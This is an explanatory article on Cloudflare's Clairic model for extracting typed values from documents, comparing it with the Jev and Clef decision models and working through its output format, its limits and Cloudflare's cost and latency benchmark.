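# Clairic, Cloudflare's model for extracting typed data from text and images

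## What Clairic is and where it came from

Clairic is an AI model that extracts single facts from text and images and returns them in a form that a computer program can use directly: a number, a date or a piece of quoted text. Cloudflare, an American company that runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, released a preview of it on 19 October 2026 and a larger version on 18 November. The model runs on Workers AI, the service through which Cloudflare rents out AI models on its own machines. Most developers give this work to a large language model (LLM), which answers by writing text. Clairic is designed to work without writing any, so that a developer who needs one number doesn't have to wait for a written answer, pay for it and then extract the number from it.

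### Reading an invoice with an LLM

A company that gets its invoices by email may want its accounting software to pay them. The software needs the order number, total and due date from each invoice. Suppliers use different layouts, so a fixed rule such as "the total is the last number on the page" soon fails. Extraction means turning free text or an image into named values like these. Each value the developer asks for is a field, and the list of fields, each with its type, is the schema. The type sets the form of the value, so the total must be a number and the due date must be a date. A typed value already has this form, so the software can add it up or sort by it immediately.

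With an LLM, the developer writes a prompt that contains the invoice and asks for the fields in JSON, a plain-text notation that programs use to exchange data. Suppose the invoice is for order 48213 and asks for $1,284.50 within 30 days of 3 November 2026. The reply should look like this:

```json
{"order_number": "48213", "total": 1284.50, "due_date": "2026-12-03"}
```

The LLM writes this line one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and usage is billed by the token. The LLM returns a string of characters formatted like data, which the software still has to convert into data. A parser splits the string into values, and a schema check then tests whether every field is there and has the right type. If either step fails, the software sends the request again. According to skills.sh's instructions for developers, a request on Workers AI can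 include a schema for the LLM to follow, or the developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and parse the response.

Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* that these calls fail in ways that are hard to spot. The LLM may emit broken JSON, with a bracket missing or a friendly remark in front, but this is harmless because the parser catches it and a retry takes only one more call. A misread digit is worse because the JSON still parses and the schema check only tests that the value is a number. If the LLM writes 1248.50 where the invoice has 1284.50, the company underpays its supplier by $36. The LLM may also return an excerpt without its location in the source. Software can search the invoice for the excerpt, but it will find no match if the LLM changed a word, and two if the phrase appears twice.

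Developers can already prevent the first of these problems, broken JSON, with constrained decoding. The software running the LLM checks the schema before each token and rules out tokens that would make the output invalid. After the LLM writes the field name "total", for example, it can continue with a number but not a sentence. The resulting JSON is well formed unless the reply hits its length limit, so broken JSON alone is a weak reason to adopt a new kind of model. But constrained decoding doesn't prevent misread digits, because 1248.50 is as valid a number as 1284.50. The LLM also still generates its output one token at a time, and the developer pays for each token.

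### Jev and the name "System One"

In mid-September 2026, a start-up called TypeSafe AI released a model that does not generate text. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models good at following instructions, the research behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) asked why models that had been so good at chat for years had automated so little. According to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation, part of the answer is that LLMs produce text for people to read, so developers who want decisions for code have to coerce the models into producing them, then parse the text into something the code can rely on.

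TypeSafe called its model Jev and the new class "System One models". The class name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, according to aDeM0Ri's Spanish-language blog post *Jev*. Most decisions in software need a quick, stable answer in a known form and little deep reasoning. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison prefers "decision models", a more accurate name for Jev, given its question types.

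A request to Jev consists of a "state", which is the text or record to judge, and a set of questions about it. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the types:

- A *noul* question (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no events) puts a statement to the model and gets back the probability that it is true.
- A *choice* question comes with a list of options and gets back one of them, along with a probability for each option and a confidence score.
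- A *score* question comes with an ordered scale, each level with its own description, and gets back a position on that scale.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who complains that a third payout in one week has bounced and that two contractors need their money by Friday. Jev assigned a probability of 0.97 to billing as the team, out of four, that should take the ticket. It assigned 0.89 to the statement that the customer needs a reply today and 0.07 to the statement that the customer wants a refund. It also rated the customer's frustration on a scale of Calm (0), Mildly annoyed (1), Frustrated (2) and Angry (3), with a probability of 0.66 on Frustrated and an expected level of 2.34. Putting the remaining 0.34 on Angry would give that expected level (0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3), so Calm and Mildly annoyed had almost no probability. A program can act on numbers like these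 directly, for instance by sending every ticket with an expected level above 2.5 to a senior agent.

Almeida also wrote that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true in a narrow sense. Jev cannot return a fifth team when the request lists four, or a word where the code requires a number, but it can still send the ticket to the wrong team.

Jev's pricing was also unusual. LLM providers charge for both input and output tokens, with output costing roughly five times as much by Almeida's estimate. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Willison pointed out that this is less than the $0.05 charged for GPT-5 Nano, a very cheap OpenAI model. Free output makes sense because Jev produces its answers in the same run through the network that reads the input, and TypeSafe AI reports that extra questions barely change the response time. Almeida conceded that the company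 cannot prove that it does not subsidise the price.

### Clef, and the answers nobody can list

Imitations appeared within days. By 21 September, Willison had pointed to Kev, a set of small Jev-like models that a developer had built from Qwen, a family of LLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cloudflare's version followed on 1 October, when *Introducing Clef* (2026) presented two decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a service for tuning them on a customer's own data. The models were the first that the Workers AI team had trained itself. Clef has 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Clef-flash has 9 billion.

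Clef takes the same question types in the same request format as TypeSafe's Jev, so a developer can switch from Jev by changing the address and the model name, according to Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* and earlier entries in the same changelog. It answers up to 64 questions per request and accepts up to four images. TypeSafe has kept Jev's design secret, while Cloudflare published Clef's weights (the full set of parameters) under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell them. Cloudflare also disclosed the underlying models. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026) quotes The Register's report that Clef is built on Qwen3.8-27B and Clef-flash on Qwen3.5-9B. Both Qwen models are LLMs, which Cloudflare uses here only for reading. Cloudflare says Clef beats Jev on most benchmarks,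 based on its own measurements.

On 9 October Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) added a third model, which also takes in audio and video. The company also cut the price of Clef-flash from $0.090 to $0.038 per million input tokens, just below Jev's. To make this possible, it shortened the longest input that the hosted Clef-flash accepts from 64,000 tokens to 24,000, a limit that only 0.24% of requests had exceeded. The usable length may be shorter. The *Cloudflare* listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many providers, warned in the autumn that Workers AI was cutting off long texts for Clef and Clef-flash after roughly the first 2,000 tokens, which is enough for a support ticket but not a long contract.

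Clef is the wrong tool for the invoice at any length, because all of its question types need the possible answers in the request, and nobody can list every possible invoice total beforehand. In *Cloudflare 推出全新抽取模型 Clairic，不生成文本直接输出强类型结构化数据*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that Clef suits choices among given options, while Clairic is for answers that no one can list in advance, such as an invoice total, a delivery date, the number of days a shipment ran late or the likely cost of a repair.

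In one of the early experiments with Jev that Willison collected, Fatih Kadir Akın wrote a program that asks Jev how many spaces to put before a word and offers it every answer from 0 to 10. Eleven options are manageable, but an invoice total between one cent and $10,000 has a million possible values. A developer could get around this by having ordinary code find every amount on the invoice and Clef choose which one is the total, and Almeida does list extraction among the uses of System One models. This probably works well when the answer is on the page, but it fails for the due date in the example above, which the invoice doesn't state and someone has to work out from "within 30 days". Another experiment, by Kyle Pena, turns Jev into a chatbot by repeatedly asking it which symbol comes next. A developer could have it spell out a total digit by digit in the same way, but this would bring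 back the token-by-token writing that was the reason for leaving LLMs.

### The releases of Clairic

Cloudflare's *Introducing Clairic, a new System One class of extraction models* (2026) announced the preview on 19 October, five weeks after Jev. The company described a model that can compute, estimate and forecast as well as extract values. A developer sends text, up to four images and a schema, and gets back, for each field, a value of the right type or null (no value). The request differs enough from a decision request that OpenRouter, which listed Clairic on 30 October, gave it a separate interface. Cloudflare presents Clairic and Clef as model families that work together. Clairic turns the document into data, and then Clef or the developer's own code decides what to do with it.

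The preview had 9 billion parameters, and Cloudflare called it an early checkpoint, meaning a snapshot of a model still in training. Cloudflare ended the preview a month later with *An updated Clairic and Clairic-flash are now open-weight* (2026). It gave the name Clairic to a 27-billion-parameter model and added a 9-billion-parameter model called Clairic-flash.

| Version | Released | Parameters | Address on Workers AI | Weights |
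|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairic (preview) | 19 October 2026 | 9 billion | @cf/cloudflare/clairic | Not public; release planned |
| Clairic | 18 November 2026 | 27 billion | Same as the preview | Open |
| Clairic-flash | 18 November 2026 | 9 billion | Its own | Open |

The November release also added PDF input, so a developer no longer has to convert an invoice into text or pictures before sending it.

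Software that called Clairic in October and still calls the same address now gets answers from a model three times the size, without any change to its code. Anyone who tuned a system to the preview, say by picking the confidence score below which a person has to check an invoice, should test that setting again. Published measurements from October describe the 9-billion-parameter preview, so they are only a rough guide to the present Clairic.

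Because Clairic's weights are open, a company can run it on its own machines and keep its invoices in-house. Clairic's licence determines what else the company may do with the weights, and Clef's Apache terms do not automatically extend to Clairic. The two Clairic models are the same sizes as Clef and Clef-flash, which is consistent with both pairs being built from the same two Qwen models. This is weak evidence, though, because 27 and 9 billion are standard Qwen sizes.

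As with Jev and Clef, Cloudflare charges for input only. The preview cost $0.10 per million input tokens, and Cloudflare scheduled a rise to $0.24, the price of Clef, for 1 December. The savings depend heavily on which LLM Clairic replaces. GLM-5.3, a large LLM from the Chinese company Z.ai that Cloudflare also hosts, costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. For a million invoices of 1,500 tokens each, including the instructions, with a 50-token JSON reply to each, GLM-5.3 would cost $2,100 for input and $220 for the replies. It also reasons in writing before it answers, which users cannot switch off, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning per invoice would add $4,400. Clairic would do the same job for $150 at the preview price and $360 at the later one. In Cloudflare's own comparison, on a damaged-product claim, using Clairic instead of GLM-5.3 cut run time by 69%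 and cost by 49% for the whole pipeline.

Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight Google LLM on the same platform, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter. With its optional reasoning turned off, processing the million invoices would cost $165. Clairic would cost $15 less at its preview price, but more than twice as much at $0.24. A company that can already trust a small LLM with its invoices would therefore need a reason other than price to switch, such as speed, fewer errors or the pointers back to the source text.

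## How Clairic turns a document into typed values

Two possible reasons for switching to Clairic are its speed and its pointers back to the source, and both depend on how the model produces its answers. The October preview computed its values in a single pass of the document through the network. The models that replaced it in November write ordinary text and numbers token by token, working on all the fields at the same time, so the claim that Clairic generates no text is now only partly true.

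### The request and the response

A developer puts the document in a part of the request called the state, next to the schema and any images. The state can hold plain text or JSON, according to Local Model Watch's *「clairic」情報抽出特化型のマルチモーダルモデル* (2026). The outline below shows what a request for the invoice might contain. It has a short instruction for each field, as in the sample requests to Clef in Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input*.

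```
model:   @cf/cloudflare/clairic
state:   "Invoice for order 48213, dated 3 November 2026 ..."
images:  none
schema:
  order_number   text     "The customer's order number"
  total          number   "The amount due, including tax"
  due_date       date     "The last day for payment"
```

The response contains a value or null for each field, along with two numbers between 0 and 1. The confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and p_null estimates how likely it is that the document doesn't contain the requested value. Pogorelec reports these numbers for scalar answers (single values, as opposed to lists), while OpenRouter says they come with every field, so developers who use lists may want to check a real response before relying on the numbers.

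Null is different from zero. An invoice with a tax line of $0.00 should give 0, and an invoice with no tax line should give null, because the supplier may have forgotten the tax or included it in the prices. Accounting software that turns both into 0 loses that distinction.

The schema can be any length. 杨 reports that when a request has more fields than the model can handle at once, the service splits them into several jobs that run in parallel. Splitting should add little waiting time, but each job presumably has to process the document again. A developer extracting hundreds of fields from a long contract may want to check whether Cloudflare bills for the document once or once per job.

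### The field types

Sources differ on how many field types the preview had. 杨 gives seven without naming them, while OpenRouter names eight. Both could be right if Cloudflare counted two of the eight, such as dates and times, as one type. The list has since grown, and Local Model Watch gives thirteen types for the November version.

| Field type | What the program gets | Example | Among OpenRouter's eight |
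|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A piece of text from the input | Order number 48213 | Yes |
| Number | A number | Total of 1284.50 | Yes |
| Date | A calendar date | Due date, 2026-12-03 | Yes |
| Time | A time of day | Delivery at 14:30 | Yes |
| Duration | A length of time | 11 days | Yes |
| List | Several values | The amount in each row of an invoice | Yes |
| Estimate | A likely value with a range | Cost of a repair | Yes |
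| Forecast | A likely future value with a range | Tomorrow's number of orders | Yes |
| Date and time | Both in one value | When a payment failed | No |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether the invoice mentions a discount | No |
| Enum | One option from a fixed list | Currency: USD, EUR or GBP | No |
| Object | A group of named values | A supplier's name and address | No |
| Calculation | The result of arithmetic | Price plus tax | No |

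Boolean and enum fields overlap with Clef's work. A developer can now ask for an invoice's total and its currency in the same request. Going by the October list, this would have taken one call to Clairic and another to Clef.

杨 writes that Clairic returns a median and an 80% interval for an estimate or a forecast. The true figure should be as likely to lie above the median as below it, and should fall inside the interval in 80% of cases. A developer can also request all 99 percentiles, which is useful when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. A shop that loses more by running out of stock than by overstocking might order at the 90th percentile of forecast demand instead of the median.

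### Pointing at the source

Extracted text comes with character offsets, which are the positions where it begins and ends in the input. In the string "Invoice for order 48213", counting from 0, the order number starts at position 18 and ends just before position 23. Software can read the characters between these positions and compare them with the returned value, or highlight them for someone checking the invoice. If a phrase appears twice, the offsets show which occurrence the model used.

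A well-known way for a model to produce offsets is to mark the start and end of a span. It may or may not be Clairic's method, but it shows how a network can quote without writing. The network gives every token in the input two scores, one for being the first token of the answer and one for being the last. The probability that the answer starts at token *i*, with start score *s*ᵢ, is

P(start at *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

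where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the token "48213" has a start score of 6 and the only three other tokens have 2, 1 and 0, its probability is 403 / 415, or 0.97. The program does the same for the end, picks the best pair in which the start doesn't come after the end, and copies the characters in between. An extra "no answer" position, with scores of its own, can supply the probability that the value is missing.

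A model that works like this can't misspell an order number, because ordinary code copies it, but the model can still pick the wrong number. Offsets can't locate a value in a photograph, which has no characters to count, so an employee has to find the amount on a photographed receipt by eye.

### Why writing takes time

An LLM can read its whole prompt in one run through the network because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. When it writes, it needs another run for every token because each new token depends on the ones before it. If reading takes *R* seconds and each further run takes *t*, a reply of *n* tokens takes about *R* + *n* × *t*. In *Parallel Token Generation for Language Models*, Draxler, Will and colleagues (2025) call this the latency bottleneck of autoregressive decoding, which means writing each token based on the earlier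 ones.

Much of *t* goes into moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor, which happens again for each token. The larger Clairic's files take up 51.7 GB, according to Local Model Watch. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, can move about 3,350 GB per second, so a model this size needs at least 15 milliseconds per token on a single chip. At that rate, a 50-token JSON reply takes about 0.8 seconds, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning add about 15 seconds. Providers can cut these times by spreading a model over several chips, but a reply twice as long still takes about twice as long to write.

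Cloudflare's measurements of Moondream 3.1, a small vision model on Workers AI, give a rough idea of how output length affects speed. On simple images, the model took about 480 milliseconds to write a caption and about 145 to return the coordinates of an object. The caption's extra tokens probably account for most of the difference.

In a single pass, *n* is zero and only *R* remains, so a 40-character order number takes no longer than a 5-character one. Longer documents still take more time. For Clef, which also answers in a single pass, Cloudflare reports a median time of 152 milliseconds for inputs of about 800 tokens and 1,635 milliseconds for about 16,000.

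### The change in November

Cloudflare gave up part of this advantage with the November release. *CloudflareがClairicを一般公開し、軽量版Clairic-flashも出した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that preview customers wanted to extract items from pictures of receipts and values from support tickets. After this feedback, Cloudflare replaced the single pass for ordinary text and number fields with a method it calls parallel slot autoregressive generation.

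Each field gets a slot of its own. According to Local Model Watch, the model writes the value into the slot one token at a time, choosing each token on the basis of those already in the slot, and stops when it reaches the slot's end marker. All the slots advance together, so the time depends on the longest value instead of the sum of all of them:

time ≈ *R* + max(*n*₁, *n*₂, …) × *t*

Suppose every character in the invoice is one token. Including end markers, the order number takes 6 tokens and the total, 1284.50, takes 8. The model needs 8 runs, or about 0.12 seconds at 15 milliseconds each, compared with 0.8 seconds for the JSON reply. Clairic therefore keeps most of its speed advantage when the values are short. The advantage is smaller if a developer asks for a whole contract clause, because a clause of 300 tokens needs 300 runs.

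One plausible reason Cloudflare would accept slower answers is that tokens chosen separately may not fit together. Draxler and colleagues describe the assumption that tokens are independent of each other as restrictive. Suppose an invoice lists $1,190.00 before tax and $1,284.50 after tax, and the model gives both a similar probability of being the total. If it chose every digit separately, it could return 1184.50 or 1290.00, neither of which is on the invoice. If it writes the digits in order, each can depend on the ones before it, so after "12" only 1284.50 fits. It may still choose the wrong amount, but that amount will be on the invoice. This can only be a guess about what went wrong with the preview, because how it produced its numbers is not public.

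The change is a drawback for anyone who chose Clairic to avoid misread digits, because a model that writes an order number digit by digit can get one wrong, just as an LLM can. Checking values against the source text is therefore more useful than it was in October. Pogorelec described the offsets for the preview, so a developer should confirm that the November models still return them. Even without offsets, software can search the invoice for the returned order number and set the invoice aside if it finds no match.

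The slots also seem separate, since each builds only on its own tokens. Nothing in this method forces the price, tax and total to add up.

### What is known about the model's construction

The larger Clairic uses the same base model as Clef, which Local Model Watch identifies as Qwen3.8-27B. It also lists Clairic's licence as Apache 2.0, the same as Clef's, so companies may use and change the model. Cloudflare added dedicated heads to the base model and trained them for predicted values, durations, calculated dates and explicit arithmetic. A head is a small set of layers at the end of a network that turns its internal numbers into one kind of answer. An LLM normally has a single head, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. A head for durations can instead return a length of time directly.

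According to press reports, neither release included details of what the training documents were, how many there were, whether people or other models labelled them, or how Cloudflare trained the confidence scores. TypeSafe has named its method for Jev, "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but the name alone isn't enough to repeat the training. Open weights let researchers examine and test the finished network, but, as technews points out, they don't reveal the data used to train it.

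Local Model Watch estimates that the larger Clairic needs about 62 GB of memory, so a company running it on its own hardware would need a data-centre chip with 80 GB. Two popular programs for running models, llama.cpp and vLLM, recognise the architecture name in Clairic's files, which is that of an ordinary Qwen model, but they may not run the heads Cloudflare added. A company can check this by sending the same documents to its own copy and to Workers AI and comparing the answers.

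### A customer email with a missing tracking number

Cloudflare published a sample customer email that shows extraction, arithmetic and a missing value together. The email gives a price of $649.00 and tax of $52.10 but no total. Asked for the total, the preview returned $701.10, which is correct. It also counted 11 days between the delivery and the date on which the customer wrote. The schema asked for a tracking number too, and the email didn't contain one. In simplified form, the three answers were:

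```
total_paid        value: 701.10
days_since        value: 11
tracking_number   value: null     p_null: 1
                  guess: 52.10    confidence: 0.42
```

The last answer is correctly null, and p_null, the probability that the number is missing, is 1. The answer needs careful reading because the response still includes a fallback guess, the tax, which is the model's best candidate if it had to name one.

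A confidence of 0.42 looks odd next to a p_null of 1. If the tracking number is certainly missing, the probability that it is 52.10 must be zero. The numbers fit together only if the confidence score answers a narrower question, such as how likely this candidate would be if the email did contain a tracking number. On that reading, the probability that the guess is right is

(1 − p_null) × confidence = (1 − 1) × 0.42 = 0

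and the remaining 0.58 belongs to other candidates in the email. This is an inference from one example, but it has a practical consequence: a program shouldn't look at the confidence score alone. Another email might lack a tracking number but contain a long order number that looks very much like one. The confidence in that guess could be 0.95, and only null and p_null would give the mistake away.

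The careless version of the program is easy to write. Programmers often use "or" to fill an empty value with a default:

```
t = response.tracking_number
order.tracking = t.value or t.guess      # stores 52.10
```

Because the value is null, the program takes the guess and stores the tax as a tracking number. No error message appears, since 52.10 is a perfectly good piece of text. The mistake comes to light when someone tries to trace the parcel. A more careful program looks at null and p_null first:

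```
t = response.tracking_number

if t.value is null or t.p_null > 0.10:
    order.tracking = null
    ask the customer for the number
else if t.confidence < 0.90 or not looks_like_tracking(t.value):
    send the email to an employee
else:
    order.tracking = t.value
```

The limits of 0.10 and 0.90 are only examples. A company should set them by running the model on its own old emails, for which it knows the answers. The function `looks_like_tracking` is ordinary code that checks the format. Standard UPS tracking numbers, for example, have 18 characters and begin with "1Z", so 52.10 would fail even if the model returned it with full confidence.

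### Well formed and wrong

The sample email is a good test of the claim that models like these don't hallucinate. Almeida supports this claim for Jev by guaranteeing that the model never makes type errors, and says a single counterexample would disprove it. Like constrained decoding, this guarantee covers only the form of the answer.

Cloudflare is more careful. Pogorelec quotes the company as saying that Clairic's architecture makes every answer "well formed, not necessarily correct". For instance, the guess in the email example has a valid form and comes from the email, but it isn't a tracking number.

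Whether such an answer is a hallucination depends on the definition. If the word means a value that appears nowhere in the source, a model that only copies spans can't hallucinate text, and storing the tax as a tracking number is an ordinary mix-up. Either way, the company has the wrong number in its database. The rest of Clairic's output could still contain hallucinations under the narrow definition. The correct total of $701.10 appears nowhere in the email, and a wrong total of $710.10 would look just as plausible. Since November, the model can also write text that isn't in the document.

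Clairic therefore has more ways to be wrong than Jev. At worst, Jev picks the wrong item from the developer's own list, whereas Clairic can return any amount of money or any date. But it can also return null, which 杨 describes as the model's answer when it lacks the information to decide. Clairic correctly returned null in the email example, but Cloudflare chose that example, and one correct null is very little evidence of how often the model gives a value when it should give none. A company can easily measure this by deleting the tracking numbers from a few hundred old emails and counting how many nulls Clairic returns.

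### Where the arithmetic stops

Clairic calculated the total correctly, which took one addition. According to Pogorelec, Cloudflare considers calculations of one or two steps reliable, but advises developers to use code for longer calculations in which each step depends on the last, and for sums over many rows of a table.

Long chains of steps are hard for any model that has to answer in a single pass. For example, calculating the payments on an invoice might mean taking 15% off the subtotal, adding 8% tax to the result, subtracting a deposit and dividing the rest into three instalments. An LLM can write down each intermediate amount and use it in the next step. A single-pass model can't, so it has to do all four steps within a fixed number of layers.

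Sums over many rows fail because one missed row makes the total wrong, so even a very good model loses accuracy quickly as the table grows. For example, a hypothetical model that handles each row correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a sum of two rows right 98% of the time (0.99²), but a sum of 60 rows right only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

Developers can avoid most calculation errors by having Clairic extract the individual values and using code to calculate the result. For an invoice, a list field can return the amount in every row, and one line of code can add them up correctly. The model may still miss a row, but the software can detect this by comparing the sum with the total printed on the invoice. For dates, 3 to 14 November is 11 days, or 12 if both the first and last day count. If Clairic returns the two dates, the company's own code can count the days according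 to its returns policy.

These warnings date from the October preview. The November models include a head for explicit arithmetic, and technews reports that Cloudflare made their handling of tables, lists and dates more stable. The limits have probably changed, but it would be rash to trust the model with a 60-row sum without testing it, and adding up the rows in code takes very little work anyway.

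### Answers without reasons

Willison raises a different objection, which applies even when the answers are right. He is uncomfortable that Jev returns only a number. If Jev marks an email as spam, the user can't find out which words led to that result. An LLM can at least offer a justification, although he notes that nobody can be sure it is accurate. When he had Jev score each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", Cupertino came top and East Palo Alto bottom, with no explanation. Willison hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, because a number alone could hide all kinds of bias.

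For quoted values, Clairic's offsets answer most of this objection. An employee who doubts an order number can jump to the highlighted characters and check it in a second or two. Offsets don't show why the model chose one passage over another. If a contract contains both a signing date and a start date, the highlight shows only which one the model took. This rarely matters for extraction, because the employee can judge the choice by reading the surrounding sentence. In this respect, offsets are better than an LLM's written justification, which the employee would also have to check against the document.

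A computed value has no single place in the text, so offsets can't be used to verify it directly. To make a total verifiable, the developer has to request the price, the tax and the total as three fields. The software then checks that 649.00 + 52.10 = 701.10, and an employee can look up the first two amounts in the email. This confirms that the total is right, which is all an accountant needs, but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

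When Clairic estimates a value, such as $250 for a repair, the document contains no amount to compare it with and no sum to repeat. The 80% interval shows how uncertain the model is, but not what the estimate is based on, so Willison's objection applies to Clairic's estimates as fully as to Jev. His remedy is to run many structured experiments, which low prices make affordable. A developer could delete one sentence at a time from a damage report and see how the estimate changes. If removing the sentence about the cracked screen lowers the estimate by $100, the screen probably mattered. If removing the customer's address lowers it, the company has found the kind of bias that worries Willison.

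## The damaged-product claim test

Cloudflare's main evidence that Clairic saves time and money is a test on one support claim for a damaged product. The company compared the speed, cost and answers of a pipeline built around Clairic with those of one that used an LLM for everything. The headline savings of 69% in time and 49% in cost are for the whole pipeline, including a written reply to the customer that neither Clairic nor Clef can produce.

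### The two pipelines

The software had to extract the facts from the claim, choose between a refund and a repair, and write the reply. In the first pipeline, which Cloudflare calls a cascade, Clairic extracted the facts, Clef made the choice and GLM-5.3 wrote the reply. In the second, GLM-5.3 did all three jobs. Pogorelec reports these results:

| | Cascade | GLM-5.3 at every step |
|---|---|---|
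| Extract the facts | 0.46 s (Clairic) | 38 s, including the choice |
| Choose refund or repair | 0.22 s (Clef) | Included above |
| Write the reply | 18.6 s (GLM-5.3) | About 23.7 s |
| Total time | 19.3 s | 61.7 s |
| Cost per million claims | $6,032 | $11,740 |

The 23.7 seconds is what remains of the 61.7 after subtracting the first two steps.

GLM-5.3 gave three repair estimates, so Cloudflare probably ran the claim three times. Pogorelec's article doesn't include the prompts or say how much reasoning Cloudflare allowed GLM-5.3, and both can change the result a lot. For example, a prompt that asks for a careful explanation of each fact makes an LLM much slower but has no effect on a model that returns only values.

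The claim was probably plain text, because GLM-5.3 apparently can't accept images. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper relative, as the first GLM model on Workers AI to accept them, and GLM-5.3 shares its base model with the older GLM-5.2. Real customers often attach a photograph of the damage. A text-only claim wouldn't test Clairic's ability to read photographs, which is one of its advantages but also a likely source of mistakes.

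### Where the 69% comes from

The cascade finished 42.4 seconds sooner:

(61.7 − 19.3) / 61.7 = 42.4 / 61.7 = 69%

Most of the time saved comes from the work that Clairic and Clef took over from GLM-5.3. They finished it in 0.68 seconds instead of 38, about 56 times as fast, which saved 37.3 seconds. The other 5.1 seconds came from a faster reply, even though the same model wrote it in both pipelines.

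Rounding can't explain why GLM-5.3 wrote the reply faster in the cascade. If the 38 seconds was rounded from a time between 37.5 and 38.5 seconds, GLM-5.3 took 23.2 to 24.2 seconds to write the reply in its own pipeline, at least 4.6 seconds longer than in the cascade. The prompt may explain the difference. In the cascade, GLM-5.3 may have received a short list of facts and a finished decision, while in the other pipeline it may have received its own longer notes. The quicker reply would then be a real benefit of using Clairic. The difference could also be due to chance, because the number of tokens a reasoning model writes varies between runs, and a busy server can delay any request. With only about three runs, chance could easily produce a gap of five seconds.

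Holding the reply time constant removes this uncertainty. If the reply had taken 23.7 seconds in both pipelines, the cascade would have taken 24.4 seconds in total and saved 60% of the time. If it had taken 18.6 seconds in both, the GLM-5.3 pipeline would have taken 56.6 seconds and the cascade would have saved 66%. A company that expects its replies to take equally long in both pipelines can therefore expect to save 60% to 66%, rather than 69%.

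Clairic and Clef ran one after the other, since the times of 0.46, 0.22 and 18.6 seconds add up to the total. A developer can run them at the same time if the choice doesn't depend on the extracted values. *Clef, Clairic, and CopilotKit* (Steyer, 2026) does this in a flight-search program. In the claim test, it would have saved at most 0.22 of the 19.3 seconds.

### The saving in other workflows

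The reply takes up 96% of the cascade's time, so the percentage depends mostly on how long the reply takes. If GLM-5.3 needs *r* seconds for it in both pipelines, the share of time saved is

(38 − 0.68) / (38 + *r*)

The top of the fraction is fixed, and a longer reply increases only the bottom.

| Time for the reply | GLM-5.3 at every step | Cascade | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 38.0 s | 0.7 s | 98% |
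| 5 s | 43.0 s | 5.7 s | 87% |
| 18.6 s | 56.6 s | 19.3 s | 66% |
| 23.7 s | 61.7 s | 24.4 s | 60% |
| 2 minutes | 158.0 s | 120.7 s | 24% |

The invoice software from the earlier example belongs in the top row, because it doesn't write to anyone. A service that sends customers a long, carefully reasoned letter is closer to the bottom row.

For the same reason, the 69% saving is a poor measure of Clairic's own speed. If Clairic had taken 4.6 seconds, ten times as long, the cascade would still have finished in 23.4 seconds and saved 62%. If it had taken no time, the saving would have been about 70%. The 27-billion-parameter model that has since replaced the preview could be noticeably slower without changing the result much.

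A customer waiting in a chat window will notice the difference between 62 seconds and 19, but one who gets an email an hour later won't. A company with a large backlog may care more about the number of requests to GLM-5.3. For each of its most capable models, which it calls frontier models, Cloudflare limits an account to 50 requests per minute if the customer pays with prepaid credits and 20 under standard billing. If GLM-5.3 falls under the higher limit and each step is one request, the GLM-5.3 pipeline can handle at most 24,000 claims a day. The cascade sends GLM-5.3 only one request per claim, so it can handle up to 72,000.

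### Where the 49% comes from

The cost saving works out as

(11,740 − 6,032) / 11,740 = 5,708 / 11,740 = 49%

The published totals don't show how much each step cost, but the prices allow an estimate. LLM Reference's *Cloudflare Workers AI* lists Clairic at $0.10 and Clef at $0.24 per million input tokens in October, and GLM-5.3 costs $1.40, plus $4.40 for output. Suppose that the claim and the instructions come to 1,000 tokens at each step, and that GLM-5.3's reply costs the same in both pipelines. A million claims then cost:

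| | Cascade | GLM-5.3 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts and choose | $340 | $6,048 |
| Write the reply | $5,692 | $5,692 |
| Total | $6,032 | $11,740 |

On these assumptions, Clairic and Clef cut the cost of their own steps by 94%. The saving for the whole pipeline is only about half as large because the reply accounts for 94% of the cascade's remaining cost.

The same estimate suggests that the reply is expensive because GLM-5.3 spent most of its output on reasoning. Reading 1,000 tokens a million times costs $1,400, which leaves $4,292 for output, or about 975 tokens per claim, and a reply to a customer rarely needs more than 200 or 300. This step is therefore the first place to look for further savings. Gemma 4 26B could read the same claim and write the same number of tokens for about $390 per million claims. Replacing GLM-5.3 with Gemma in the cascade would save another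 $5,300, almost as much as Clairic and Clef saved together. This only works if Gemma writes acceptable replies, which support staff could easily check by reading a few dozen.

The estimate also implies two very different output speeds for GLM-5.3, though the same model on the same service should write at roughly the same speed. Extraction and choice with GLM-5.3 cost $6,048, of which $2,800 would go on reading the claim twice. The remaining $3,248 pays for about 740 output tokens per claim. Writing these in 38 seconds works out to 19 tokens per second, but GLM-5.3 wrote the cascade's reply at about 52 tokens per second.

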